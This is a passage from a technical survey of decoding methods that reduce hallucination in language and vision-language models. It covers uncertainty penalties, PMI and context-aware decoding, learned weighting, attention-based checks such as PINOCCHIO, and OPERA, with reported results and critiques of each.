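*HACK*, a 2025 follow-up by Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, found that models were confident in 9% to 43% of the errors they made despite knowing the answer. Some methods for reducing hallucination did well on average but failed disproportionately on these confident errors. A detector trained specifically on them beat the general methods by a modest one to five percentage points.

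These percentages may not apply to summarizers, which take the article as input, but the mechanism probably does. For example, the phrase "on loan", which BART falsely applied to Brian Graham, is so common in transfer news that BART could easily have generated it with high probability and low entropy.

### Judging the whole response

Token-level uncertainty has another weakness, because the decoder acts on it before the text is complete. *Sequence-Level Certainty Reduces Hallucination in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) instead scores complete replies from chatbots that answer based on a given passage. The method samples five replies and picks one using either of two scores. The first is the reply's average log-probability per token. The second uses an entailment model to add up how strongly the reply agrees with the other samples, so different wordings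 of the same claim support each other.

With GPT2-small on the FaithDial test set, a classifier judged 91.2% of ordinary sampled replies faithful. Choosing by average log-probability raised this to 97.6%, and choosing by agreement raised it to 95.7%. According to one passage, Elvis Presley was born in Tupelo, Mississippi, and later moved to Memphis. The ordinary reply gave his birthplace as Memphis, while the reply chosen by agreement gave it as Mississippi. For replies from beam search, choosing by agreement increased the faithful share from 71.6% with five candidates to 78.1% with twenty, while choosing by log-probability did not improve with more candidates.

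Picking the most probable reply improves faithfulness on FaithDial, even though the most probable summary on XSum is often unsupported. The difference probably comes from the training data. FaithDial's replies were written to stay faithful to their passages, so a model trained on them gives faithful replies high probability. Many XSum references contain unsupported details, which models learn to reproduce. Wan, Wu and colleagues report only faithfulness, so the effect on fluency is unknown.

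They also tried uncertainty-aware beam search and found no clear benefit. The faithful share was 65.0%, compared with 66.0% for ordinary beam search, and on two other datasets it rose by 0.5 and 1.1 points. They conclude that controlling token-level uncertainty can't effectively reduce hallucination in this task. But they set the epistemic weight to 0.2, a value they say they took from Xiao and Wang's implementation, whereas the published experiments used 10 to 80. With five models, a weight of 0.2 can lower the score by at most 0.32 per step. Such a small penalty was unlikely to have much effect, so this result is weak evidence about the method at its intended strength.

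### Uncertainty in newer decoders

Daheim, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk*, note that few methods use uncertainty while generating text, even though so many researchers have linked it to hallucination. Their own method keeps the idea of several models but moves the comparison from tokens to whole outputs. Each model writes a number of candidates, and the decoder chooses

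$$\hat y=\arg\max_{y'}\sum_{y}u(y,y')$$

where $u$ measures how similar two candidates are and the sum runs over the candidates from all the models. An invented detail that only one model produces will match few of the others, so it lowers the score. If even the best candidate scores poorly, the system can decline to answer. The gains were larger when the models' predictions were more diverse. With five models and ten candidates each, comparing everything takes 2,500 similarity calculations, or 500 if the decoder compares each candidate only with those from its own model.

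A single beam search can also supply the candidates. *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (2025) estimates uncertainty from how much the finished beams differ, weighting each by its probability. For the six Manchester summaries, this should reveal disagreement over the amount if the similarity measure is sensitive to differences in numbers, but it wouldn't produce a summary that leaves the amount out.

Other recent methods use entropy to direct the search but don't subtract it from a score. Van der Poel and colleagues use it similarly, to decide when to apply their PMI penalty. *Entropy-informed Decoding* (2026) uses it to determine how widely the search branches. *Thinking in Uncertainty* (2026) finds that models reasoning about images have high entropy at transition words, which often precede hallucinations. At such points, its decoder continues with an internal representation instead of choosing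 a single word, and directs more attention to the image. The method most similar to the original penalty is in *Optimizing Decoding Paths in Masked Diffusion Models by Quantifying Uncertainty* (2025). It works with models that fill in blanks in a text instead of writing from left to right, and during generation it replaces high-entropy partial texts with copies of low-entropy ones.

*From Uncertainty to Trust* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) applies epistemic uncertainty to the image input of vision-language models. The method translates each image patch into a distribution over words and measures how far it differs from the average patch. The decoder then predicts the next word three times, each time with some of the most unusual patches hidden at random, and takes a majority vote. This needs only one model, but it uses "epistemic" in a different sense, since an unusual patch may simply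 be informative, like the one in the paper's illustration that reads as "Berlin". To hide fewer useful patches, the decoder can first make a provisional guess and protect the patches that match it. With InstructBLIP, the share of captions containing a hallucinated object fell from 27.9% to 24.5%, while the share of real objects mentioned stayed at about 80%. With LLaVA-1.5, the hallucination rate fell from 42.2% to 39.8%, an improvement about as large as the reported standard deviations.

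*Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents USteer, which changes the model's internal state during generation. At each step, USteer measures how closely a late layer's output aligns with the direction that represents the most likely next token, then adjusts the output to align more closely. Because this happens before the model chooses a token, it can change the result of greedy decoding, which a prefix-level penalty cannot do. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy rose from 58.5% to 63.3%, a difference of only 11 answers out of 229. Qwen-2.5-3B gained between 0.4 and 2.2 points on four datasets, and the time per token rose by 2% to 6%. These tests measure whether answers are correct, not whether a source document supports them. USteer increases confidence in whichever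 token the layer already ranks highest, which seems unlikely to help when the model is confidently wrong.

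## Penalties from comparing predictions with and without the source

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) scores each possible next word by comparing its probability when the model has the article with its probability when it doesn't. If the two are equal, the article gave the model no reason to prefer that word. An entropy penalty, by contrast, is the same for every possible next word, so it can't distinguish an invented sum of money from a harmless choice of phrasing.

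For a token $v$ after a prefix $h$, with source $x$, the decoding score is

$$s(v)=\log p(v\mid h,x)-\lambda\log p(v\mid h)$$

With $\lambda=1$, this score is the PMI. Log-probabilities are never above zero, so subtracting $\lambda$ times a token's log-probability without the source raises its score, and raises it most for the rarest tokens. A token with probability 0.5 without the source gains $0.7\lambda$, while one with probability 0.0001 gains $9.2\lambda$. Common text is penalized only relative to rarer text, which gains more.

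### One beam, and a word that doesn't fit

Suppose an article describes a grant to a university in Manchester without giving the amount, and the decoder has generated "The university has been awarded". The probabilities are invented, and bold marks the winner at each weight.

| Next token | With the article | Without it | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=0.6$ | $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "£3.5m" | 0.30 | 0.30 | **−1.20** | −0.48 | 0.00 |
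| "funding" | 0.05 | 0.01 | −3.00 | **−0.23** | 1.61 |
| "Manchester" | 0.002 | 0.0001 | −6.21 | −0.69 | **3.00** |

The amount isn't in the article, so "£3.5m" is equally likely with and without the article. "Funding" is five times more likely with the article and scores higher than the invented amount once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.53. All three tokens follow the same prefix, so this penalty works with a single beam, where an entropy or rejection penalty has no effect.

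"Manchester" is twenty times more likely with the article than without it, only because the article mentions the city. Above a weight of 0.70, it scores highest, and the summary reads "has been awarded Manchester". The range of weights that gives a good result is narrow in this example, and the same range may not work at the next word.

Bayes' theorem shows where the fluency goes. For a whole summary $y$,

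$$\log p(y\mid x)-\lambda\log p(y)=(1-\lambda)\log p(y\mid x)+\lambda\log p(x\mid y)-\lambda\log p(x)$$

The last term is the same for every summary. As $\lambda$ rises, the score depends less on how probable the summary is and more on how well one could guess the article from it. At $\lambda=1$ only the second factor matters, so a jumble of distinctive names from the article could score very well.

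This problem predates the use of PMI for summaries. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (2015), Li, Galley and colleagues wanted to stop chatbots from answering "I don't know" to nearly everything, including "what is your name". They warn that the subtraction penalizes fluent replies as well as generic ones. Giving the subtracted term a weight below 1 should have kept the grammar intact, but their model still produced ungrammatical replies. The errors tended to come late in a sentence, so they applied the subtraction only to the first few words. With that restriction, BLEU on Twitter conversations rose from 4.31 to 4.86, and the share of distinct two-word sequences rose from 0.107 to 0.175.

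PMI should catch some errors that entropy misses. BART would probably give the false "on loan" in the Brian Graham summary a high probability even without the article, so PMI would penalize the phrase even if BART's entropy was low. Intrinsic errors, such as calling Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor", are harder to catch. The article itself makes the misused words more likely, so PMI may well raise their scores.

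### Conditional PMI

Van der Poel and colleagues limit the damage by subtracting only when the model is uncertain:

$$s(v)=\log p(v\mid h,x)-\lambda\,\mathbb{1}\{H(h)\ge\tau\}\,\log p(v\mid h)$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the entropy $H(h)$ reaches the threshold $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. They tested this on XSum with a beam of five, using BART and a smaller summarizer they trained from scratch. The probabilities without the source came from a separate language model they trained on XSum articles and summaries.

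The threshold is used because hallucinations tend to start where entropy is high. On 500 references with human labels, BART's entropy averaged 3.12 at the first token of a hallucination, compared with 2.39 at supported tokens. The main text attributes these two figures to BART, and the appendix attributes them to the smaller model. The main text is probably right, because a calibrated model's average surprisal should be close to its entropy. The average log-probability of supported tokens was −2.15 for BART and −3.58 for the smaller model, so BART's surprisal is closer to 2.39.

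Subtracting at every step lowered ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE based on the longest shared word sequence, by 3.13%, while subtracting only above the threshold lowered it by 0.98%. The 0.98% drop seems to be for the smaller model, since BART's ROUGE-L was 0.372 with and without conditional PMI.

The gains in faithfulness are small and mixed:

| Model | Decoding | FACTScore | FactCC |
|---|---|---|---|
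| BART | Beam search | 0.126 | 0.232 |
| BART | Conditional PMI | 0.128 | 0.227 |
| Smaller model | Beam search | 0.155 | 0.221 |
| Smaller model | Conditional PMI | 0.167 | 0.193 |

FACTScore here averages the labels from an automatic hallucination detector. It is unrelated to the later FActScore, which splits long texts into claims. Van der Poel and colleagues trust FACTScore more than FactCC because its detector was trained on XSum, while FactCC was trained on CNN/Daily Mail. That is a fair reason, but for the smaller model FactCC fell more than twice as much as FACTScore rose, and there were no human ratings to resolve the disagreement.

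They also checked whether the new score penalizes known hallucinations in the 500 references. For BART, the score fell by an average of 0.13 for the first token of a hallucination and 0.07 for a supported token. The larger drop for hallucinations is the intended effect, but they had chosen $\lambda$ and $\tau$ on the same 500 references, partly to minimize the score of those first tokens, so some of the difference comes from that tuning.

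The chosen threshold for BART was about 3.60, well above the average entropy of 3.12 at the start of a hallucination. Many hallucinations must therefore begin with the subtraction switched off, which could explain why so little changed. The threshold also removes PMI's possible advantage on confident errors, because errors with low entropy never trigger the subtraction.

One published example is from an article about a driver who had been drinking and killed a motorcyclist. In BART's summary, "a man" had been jailed, and conditional PMI changed this to "a drink-driver", which is more specific and correct. The smaller model's summary got worse with conditional PMI and included the claim that the driver had "crashed into a car which killed a couple".

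### Comparing with the topic instead of with nothing

A language model that hasn't seen the article has to predict words for any news story. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Abstractive Summarization with Domain-Conditional Mutual Information*, argue that this makes it the wrong comparison, because summarizers fall back on words that are common for the topic. In their example, the article said that the Scottish Chambers of Commerce expected many businesses to have "a successful 2017", but conditional PMI produced a summary saying that the group had "issued a warning" about the economy. "Warning" is common in economic news but presumably much less so in news generally, so the subtraction barely penalized it.

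Their version gives both models a short description of the topic, $d$:

$$s(v)=\log p(v\mid h,x,d)-\lambda\,\mathbb{1}\{H>\tau\}\,\log p(v\mid h,d)$$

The description consists of three keywords that a program extracts from the article, plus the phrase "that is to say". For the Scottish article, the keywords were "economy", "businesses" and "GDP". In the new summary, the group expected a "successful" year.

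AlignScore is a learned measure of how well a source supports a text. On 11,333 XSum articles, BART's AlignScore was 60.02 with beam search, 60.09 with conditional PMI and 60.78 with the topic added. ROUGE-L was 35.90, 35.90 and 35.81, respectively. The AlignScore gain with the topic added is statistically significant but small. Some of it may come from the keywords in the summarizer's input rather than from the subtraction, since the keywords could steer the summarizer towards the article's main points.

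In these experiments the threshold mattered less than one would expect from van der Poel and colleagues' figures. Plain PMI at every step scored 60.06 on AlignScore and 35.88 on ROUGE-L, almost the same as beam search. Topic-based PMI at every step scored 60.57 and 35.76. Chae and colleagues tuned the weights by search, and a small enough weight does little harm even when the decoder applies it at every step.

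Two of the authors examined the summaries of 500 articles, looking for errors in those with an AlignScore of 0.5 or less. They found errors in 232. In 120 of these, the keywords had failed to capture the topic, and in 57 the topic was right but a number, name or statistic was wrong. The other 55 included cases where a heavy penalty on topical words had kept out the direct expression and left the summary ambiguous.

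A baseline in the same paper, a random sentence copied from the article, got an AlignScore of 97.64 but a ROUGE-L of only 11.09. Faithfulness scores like this can therefore be high even when the output doesn't summarize the article.

### Context-aware decoding

Large language models don't need a second model for the comparison. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, run the same model twice at each step, once with the article and the instruction to summarize it, and once with the instruction alone. Their method, context-aware decoding (CAD), draws the next token from

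$$\mathrm{softmax}\bigl[(1+\alpha)\,z_{\text{with}}-\alpha\,z_{\text{without}}\bigr]$$

where $z$ stands for the logits, the raw scores that the softmax function turns into probabilities. If the article makes no difference to the prediction, the two logits are equal and the formula returns the ordinary distribution.

Dividing by $1+\alpha$ doesn't change the order of the tokens, so CAD ranks them as PMI does with $\lambda=\alpha/(1+\alpha)$. The setting for summarization, $\alpha=0.5$, corresponds to $\lambda=1/3$. In the grant example, "£3.5m" would rank first until $\alpha$ reached 1.1, and "Manchester" would rank first from about 2.3. Shi and colleagues' cautious setting would therefore avoid the ungrammatical word but leave the invented sum in first place.

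Shi et al. tested context-aware decoding (CAD) with eight models on CNN/Daily Mail and XSum. One of their measures of faithfulness was FactKB, a consistency classifier built on a language model with added factual knowledge. CAD improved every score they report. With LLaMA-30B on XSum, FactKB rose from 47.7 to 66.4 and ROUGE-L from 18.7 to 22.0. The instruction-tuned FLAN-T5 models gained less. The 11B version rose from 29.8 to 35.0 on FactKB and from 19.4 to 20.0 on ROUGE-L. In one example, ordinary decoding named a late Irish actor "Pat Lally" and gave his age as 82, but the article supported neither detail. The CAD summary said "Actor Lally, best known for Glenroe and Ballykissangel".

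ROUGE-L went up, which is surprising because every penalty on BART lowered it or left it unchanged. One reason may be the baseline, since Shi and colleagues used nucleus (top-p) sampling, drawing each token from the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to 0.9. Sampling makes mistakes that a search for the most likely text would avoid. CAD can reduce those mistakes just by concentrating the probabilities, as sampling at a lower temperature would. For example, if two tokens have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 with the article and 0.5 each without it, CAD with $\alpha=0.5$ moves them to 0.78 and 0.22.

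*Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models* (Yang, Si and Lin, 2025) reports a dialogue experiment in which a judge model rated 79.7% of Llama-2-7B's replies faithful with nucleus sampling, 86.9% with greedy search and 90.4% with CAD. Greedy search therefore achieved about two thirds of CAD's gain over nucleus sampling, without any subtraction.

CAD helps most when the document contradicts what the model learned in training. On questions where researchers had replaced the answer in the document with a random name, LLaMA-30B's accuracy rose from 9.6% to 37.7% with $\alpha=1$. But on the original questions, FLAN-T5 11B's accuracy fell from 85.5% to 82.5%. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to FLAN-T5's training on that dataset.

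Xu (2023) repeated the news experiments with eight models and found that the gains mostly held. On datasets where the summary must answer a query, ROUGE fell as $\alpha$ rose. Running the model twice at each step also slows decoding. CAD has since become a standard baseline for other methods, including the entailment penalty of Harary and colleagues.

### Learning the weight at each token

A fixed $\alpha$ subtracts just as hard from "of" as from a sum of money. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SARA*, let the weights change at every token. They also add a third prediction, from a version of the article that an extractive summarizer has cut down to its ten or so most important sentences:

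$$\mathrm{softmax}\bigl[(1+a_t)(b_t z_{\text{article}}+c_t z_{\text{key}})-a_t z_{\text{without}}\bigr],\qquad b_t+c_t=1$$

A small network takes the language model's internal features as input and outputs the three weights, each between 0 and 1. It is trained by reinforcement learning, with the sum of ROUGE and FactKB as the reward, while the language model stays unchanged. In the table, "LLaMA" is LLaMA-2-Chat 7B, WikiHow is a set of instructional articles, and NYT50 comes from the New York Times.

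| Model and dataset | FactKB: plain | CAD | SARA | ROUGE-L: plain | CAD | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, CNN/DM | 91.3 | 93.1 | 94.0 | 33.6 | 34.0 | 34.6 |
| LLaMA, WikiHow | 83.6 | 84.8 | 85.5 | 23.2 | 22.9 | 23.2 |
| LLaMA, NYT50 | 85.3 | 88.1 | 89.5 | 31.4 | 33.3 | 33.5 |
| Mistral 7B, WikiHow | 69.9 | 78.0 | 77.1 | 23.3 | 23.5 | 24.1 |
| GPT-Neo 3B, CNN/DM | 70.5 | 83.6 | 85.2 | 26.3 | 30.7 | 31.7 |

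In most rows, scores differ more between plain decoding and CAD than between CAD and SARA. SARA's training reward includes FactKB, so a higher FactKB score is weak evidence that its summaries are better.

With GPT-Neo, CAD scored 83.6 on FactKB. Adding the key sentences with fixed, equal weights raised this to 84.6, and learning the weights token by token raised it to 85.2. When Liu, Zhu and colleagues removed FactKB from the reward, the score fell back to 84.6, the same as with fixed weights. So the key sentences account for most of the improvement over CAD, and the learned weights raise the FactKB score only when the training rewards it directly.

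The same tests show that too much subtraction lowers the scores. With plain CAD on GPT-Neo, FactKB rose from 70.5 at $\alpha=0$ to 83.6 at $\alpha=0.5$, then fell to 73.9 at $\alpha=1$. Over the same settings, ROUGE-L rose from 26.3 to 30.7, then fell to 28.4. Most of the gain in faithfulness was already lost at $\alpha=1$, which is equivalent to a PMI weight of only 0.5.

GPT-4 ranked GPT-Neo's summaries of 200 articles from each dataset. On CNN/Daily Mail, it ranked SARA first for faithfulness in 60% of cases, CAD in 31% and plain decoding in 9%. It ranked SARA first for quality, which included coherence, in 56% of cases, CAD in 35% and plain decoding in 9%. With LLaMA, a batch of 16 took 5.9 seconds with plain decoding, 7.3 with CAD and 9.7 with SARA.

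### Subtracting less often, or adding instead

Subtraction can also overturn a correct answer that the source supports. In *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, Tao and Agrawal (2026) asked who played Dumbledore after the first actor died, and supplied a passage that named Michael Gambon. Llama models and similar systems can often answer this from memory, so the correct answer may already be probable without the passage, and subtraction then penalizes it. Suppose "Gambon" has probability 0.60 with the passage and 0.55 without it, while "Harris", the first actor, has 0.30 and 0.05. CAD with $\alpha=0.5$ ranks Harris first because the passage raised his probability more. In the actual test, ordinary decoding with the passage gave Gambon, while CAD and two variants that adapt the weight all gave Richard Harris.

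At each token, Tao and Agrawal's decoder compares the predictions made with and without the passage. If they are similar and the one without the passage is confident, it uses that one. Otherwise it uses the prediction with the passage if that is decisive, and falls back on a subtraction if it isn't. On six sets of questions, the fallback produced 1% to 2% of the tokens. Removing it changed accuracy by at most one percentage point in a small test with 100 questions per set. The method also had the best AlignScore on a set of dialogue summaries, but most of the evidence is from short answers, where one token can determine the answer. *Accept or Repair* (2026) also covers keeping the answers that a passage supports.

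Another option is to raise the scores of source words without subtracting anything. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) adds a bonus to the logit of every token that occurs in the source, and the bonus is larger when the source changes the model's prediction more. With Llama-3-8B on XSum, this method scored 66.9 on FactKB, compared with 45.8 for CAD, and 12.6 on ROUGE-L, compared with 12.9. However, a bonus for source words encourages copying, and copied sentences score very well on automatic measures of faithfulness.

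Yang, Si and Lin go further and reverse the sign. They work on chatbots that answer from a supplied passage, and they observe that such chatbots often recite the passage instead of replying to the user. The prediction without the passage is the more conversational of the two, so their method, Collaborative Decoding (CoDe), mixes it in:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\bigl[\alpha_t z_{\text{with}}+(1-\alpha_t)z_{\text{without}}\bigr]$$

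The weight $\alpha_t$ rises when the prediction with the passage is more confident than the one without it, and when the two predictions disagree. With the preferred setting, two equally confident predictions that agree completely give $\alpha_t=0.75$, so the passage-free prediction gets a quarter of the weight, and less as the predictions diverge. CoDe then reranks the top candidates, favouring tokens that resemble words in the passage or attend strongly to it.

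Five annotators compared replies to 200 conversations and judged CoDe more faithful than all the baselines. For naturalness, they preferred CoDe 1.5 times as often as greedy search and 1.9 times as often as nucleus sampling. For creativity, they preferred it 1.25 times as often as greedy search and 5.5 times as often as CAD. Automatic measures also showed that CAD's faithfulness came with a worse fit to the conversation. With Llama-2-7B, the score for fit fell from 57.3 with greedy search to 52.8 with CAD, while CoDe scored 57.6.

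Reranking contributes the most to faithfulness. Without it, the share of replies that the judge model rated faithful fell from 90.8% to 85.5%, which is below greedy search. Removing the prediction made without the passage left the share at 90.8% but lowered the score for fit with the conversation from 57.6 to 56.8. Mixing in that prediction therefore makes the replies somewhat more natural, but it is safe only because the reranking keeps them faithful to the passage.

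On a summarization test, Yang and colleagues report an accuracy of 58.8% for CoDe, 58.1% for ordinary beam search and 57.4% for the subtraction method, CAD. Subtracting also helped less with a stronger model. With Qwen2.5-14B, the judge rated 91.9% of the dialogue replies faithful under both greedy search and CAD, but the score for using the passage without copying it fell from 39.3 with greedy search to 36.5 with CAD.

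## Attention signals, forbidden tokens and backtracking

PMI measures the article's influence by running the model again without it. Attention weights, which show how strongly the model draws on each part of the source, provide evidence without a second run because the model computes them anyway. If the model writes a person's occupation while hardly attending to the source, the occupation may be a guess.

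Low attention to the source isn't enough to flag a word as unsupported, because words like "the" and "born" don't need support from the source. A useful signal also has to separate them from words that do.

### Confident decoding

Tian, Narayan and colleagues (2019), in *Sticking to the Facts*, worked on systems that turn a table of facts into a sentence. Their main dataset, WikiBio, pairs the fact box of a Wikipedia biography with the page's opening sentence, which often contains details missing from the box. They give each possible next token $v$ a confidence score

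$$C(v)=A+(1-A)\,P_B(v)$$

$P_B$ is the token's probability under a small language model that learns typical sentence patterns but sees little of the source-specific content. $A$ is the attention score. The system makes each prediction from the sum of two vectors, $a$ from the source and $h$ from the text so far, and

$$A=\frac{\|a\|}{\tfrac12\bigl(\|a\|+\|h\|+\|a+h\|\bigr)}$$

which lies between 0 and 1. Supported words typically had attention scores of 0.6 to 0.9, while pattern words and hallucinations had 0.2 to 0.5. With invented numbers, "born" might have $A=0.3$ and $P_B=0.9$, for a confidence of 0.93. "Attorney", with $A=0.3$ and $P_B=0.02$, gets only 0.31.

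The decoder multiplies each token's probability by $C^{\kappa}$. This subtracts a penalty of $-\log C$, weighted by $\kappa$, from the token's log-probability. The system learns $\kappa$ in training (about 0.65 on WikiBio). "Attorney" loses 0.75 and "born" loses 0.05. The penalty is mild by design, since $C$ never falls below $A$. At $A=0.2$ a token loses at most 1.05, so a guessed token three times as probable as the next candidate still ranks first.

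A stricter method sets a confidence threshold. When a token scores below it, the decoder writes a blank instead, continues from there, and deletes the blanks at the end. The system also uses the confidence score in training, where it learns mainly from the high-scoring parts of each reference.

Human judges rated 500 sentences from each system. They counted a detail as faithful if either the table or the reference supported it, which is looser than the usual definition. The pointer-generator is an older network that can copy words from its input.

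| System | Faithful | Table coverage | Fluent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator | 79.6% | 39.4% | 93.6% |
| The same with confidence, no blanks | 86.8% | 37.8% | 94.6% |
| BERT-to-LSTM | 75.6% | 38.4% | 95.2% |
| Confidence version, threshold 0.5 | 79.4% | 38.7% | 97.0% |
| Confidence version, threshold 0.8 | 84.8% | 38.7% | 89.6% |
| Threshold 0.8, longer output favoured | 80.8% | 40.2% | 85.4% |

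The pointer-generator's faithfulness rose seven points with no loss of fluency, but the decoding penalty contributed little to the gain. Removing the penalty lowered precision on PARENT, an automatic measure that compares the generated text with both the table and the reference, only from 79.52 to 79.47. Training on whole references instead of just the confident parts lowered precision to 78.25.

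Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 improved faithfulness by 5.4 points but lowered fluency by 7.4. If supported words can have attention scores as low as 0.6, the drop in fluency isn't surprising, because a threshold of 0.8 will blank out some correct words.

For example, the table for Constant Vanden Stock, a former president of a Belgian football club, lacks his nationality and occupation. The plain pointer-generator called him "an American Figure Skater". With confidence scoring, its sentence stopped at "was a". The other confidence system produced "an American politician" at the lower threshold and "an American" at the higher one. "American" probably remained because it is so common in biographies that $P_B$ is high. The confidence score allows words that are likely without the source, whereas PMI penalizes them.

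### PINOCCHIO's eight checks

Confident decoding needs a specially built network. King and colleagues, having argued that BART fills gaps with its best guess, wanted something that would work on BART as it was. Their decoder, PINOCCHIO, asks yes-or-no questions about each candidate token. It looks up the five places in the article with the strongest attention in BART's last layer and takes a window of ten tokens around each. A token is allowed if it passes any one of these checks:

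1. It is one of BART's top two predictions, and the entropy is below a set limit.
2. Of BART's top ten predictions, leaving out stopwords (very common words such as "the"), at least half match the five windows.
3. The window with the most attention contains the token.
4. At least three of the five windows contain it.
5. The windows that contain it hold more than a third of the five windows' total attention.
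6. Its embedding, a vector that represents its meaning, has a similarity above 0.15 to that of some word in the windows, and it is neither capitalized nor a number.
7. It is a stopword.
8. It matches one of the top five predictions of RoBERTa, a general language model.

King and colleagues set all the thresholds by hand after inspecting about twenty examples per dataset. The entropy limit is 1.0 for XSum, with check 7 off, and 0.75 for their other dataset, scientific descriptions, with check 6 off. In preliminary tests, the BART settings didn't work unchanged on PEGASUS, another pretrained summarizer. There's little reason to expect that they would, since models can differ in how they spread probability and attention.

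The test is lenient because passing one check is enough. A confident error can pass check 1, and a phrase like "on loan" could pass check 8 just because it is common. Check 2 gives the same result for every token after a given prefix, so an invented word can pass along with the supported ones.

Checks 3 to 5 only establish that a word is in the right part of the article, so the summary can still use it incorrectly. In PINOCCHIO's summary in one published example, universities warned of "minor disruption", in quotation marks. The spokesman in the article had said "minor impact and minimal student disruption", so the quotation combines two of his words into a phrase that isn't in the article.

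### Banned paths and steps back

PINOCCHIO adds these checks to beam search as follows:

1. It extends the prefixes in the beam, leaves out any path on its banned list and takes the $2B$ most probable results.
2. It runs the checks on each of these and adds the failures to the banned list. A ban applies to one exact path, so the same token remains available after other prefixes.
3. If any candidates pass, it keeps the best $B$ and moves on.
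4. If all of them fail, it bans the current prefixes too, removes the last token from each and searches again.
5. If it has already backtracked the maximum number of times, it outputs nothing.

It also discards a finished summary that needed several backtracks (for example, more than two) and has high average entropy. In longer outputs, it deletes individual sentences with entropy above 2.75.

For the Manchester grant, the decoder might reject every amount after "has been awarded £", step back one token and produce "has been awarded funding". To drop "has been awarded" as well, it would have to step back four tokens, and by then the summary would probably be deleted.

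Backtracking doesn't always help. XSum articles refer to people as "Mr" or "Ms" and a surname, but the reference summaries give first names. BART has learned this pattern so thoroughly that banning one invented first name only makes it generate another. King and colleagues therefore bypass the search in these cases and use a program to replace any unsupported name with "Mr" or "Ms".

### What the ratings owe to silence

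King and colleagues relied on human ratings from 1 to 5 because automatic measures agreed poorly with their annotators. PINOCCHIO gave no output for 71 of 282 XSum articles and 61 of 268 scientific concepts, so the published averages for BART and PINOCCHIO cover different sets of cases. The skipped cases were harder, and BART's consistency on them was below its average by 0.44 points on XSum and 0.30 on the scientific concepts. The middle column uses these figures to estimate BART's scores on the cases that PINOCCHIO answered.

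| Rating | BART, all cases | BART, cases PINOCCHIO answered | PINOCCHIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSum, consistency | 3.91 | about 4.06 | 4.19 |
| XSum, fluency | 4.79 | not reported | 4.65 |
| Scientific, consistency | 3.61 | about 3.70 | 4.08 |
| Scientific, fluency | 4.54 | not reported | 4.34 |

About half of the gain on XSum therefore comes from skipping difficult articles. On the scientific concepts, skipping accounts for only about a fifth of the gain, so the changed wording matters much more there. The fluency losses are small, but correcting them in the same way would require BART's fluency on the skipped cases.

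The paper's abstract reports an average improvement in consistency of 68%, which is the relative rise in the share of *written* summaries with a perfect score of 5. That share rose from 28.7% to 42.2% on XSum (a rise of 47%) and from 20.9% to 39.6% on the scientific concepts (89%). If a missing summary counts as a failure, the average gain is 28%. PINOCCHIO produced about 89 perfect XSum summaries to BART's 81 (a gain of 10%), and 82 perfect scientific descriptions to BART's 56 (46%). Which average is more useful depends on whether a missing summary is better than a wrong one.

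How often PINOCCHIO produces no output also varies a lot with the data. On the ordinary test set of scientific descriptions, where the source papers often lack the needed information, it produced output for only 2,335 of 5,839 cases. On CNN/Daily Mail, whose summaries stay close to the articles, it produced output for nearly every case and left ROUGE unchanged.

The published examples show some of the loss in fluency. BART's summary said that a teenager had taken "potentially lethal" ecstasy tablets, which the article doesn't support. PINOCCHIO's summary calls the drug "unidentified", as the police did, and says that a "17-year-old teenager" was charged "after a teenager was treated in hospital after taking" it. This is more accurate than BART's summary, but the wording is repetitive and unnatural.

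### OPERA: too much attention to one earlier word

The methods above look for attention to the source, while Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *OPERA*, look for too much attention to the model's own text. When vision-language models describe an image at length, hallucinations often start within ten tokens of a point where every new token attends heavily to the same earlier one, often just a full stop. Their explanation is that this token acts as a summary of the text so far, and the model relies on it and neglects the image. After mentioning a road, for example, the model may add cars that aren't there.

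Let $\omega_{i,j}$ be the attention that token $i$ pays to an earlier token $j$, within a window of recently generated tokens. OPERA multiplies these weights down each column and takes the largest product:

$$\phi=\max_j\prod_{i\ge j}\sigma\,\omega_{i,j}$$

Beam search then subtracts $\alpha\phi$ from the token's logit. The attention weights include the candidate token's own, so the penalty can differ between tokens that follow the same prefix. The window excludes the image, so OPERA infers neglect of the image without measuring it.

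The scaling factor $\sigma$ is 50, so any weight above 0.02 becomes greater than 1 after scaling. If five tokens in a row each give a full stop a weight of 0.04, the product is $2^5=32$. With weights of 0.01, it is only 0.03. With $\alpha=1$, the penalty is therefore either almost nothing or so large that it practically bans the token. This probably explains why $\alpha$ hardly mattered. On the InstructBLIP model, raising it from 0.1 to 10 only reduced the share of captions with an absent object from 47.6% to 45.4%.

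The pattern becomes visible only after several tokens, when every beam may already contain the error, so OPERA also backtracks. If the largest product points to the same earlier token at 15 or more recent steps, the decoder returns to that token and chooses a different continuation. PINOCCHIO goes back one token at a time.

The table gives the share of 500 long captions that mention at least one object missing from the picture.

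| Model | Greedy | Beam search | OPERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 58.8% | 55.6% | 46.4% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 31.8% | 30.6% | 26.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 45.0% | 48.8% | 44.6% |
| Shikra | 55.8% | 50.4% | 36.2% |

OPERA reduces hallucination substantially on Shikra, but on LLaVA-1.5 it does essentially no better than greedy search. Most of the improvement comes from the penalty, with rollback adding between 0.6 and 5.6 points. Fluency appears unaffected on LLaVA-1.5, where GPT-4 rated OPERA's captions at 8.93, against 8.95 for beam search, but Huang, Dong and colleagues ran this test only on that model, where the method had the least effect on hallucination.

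### Later tests of OPERA

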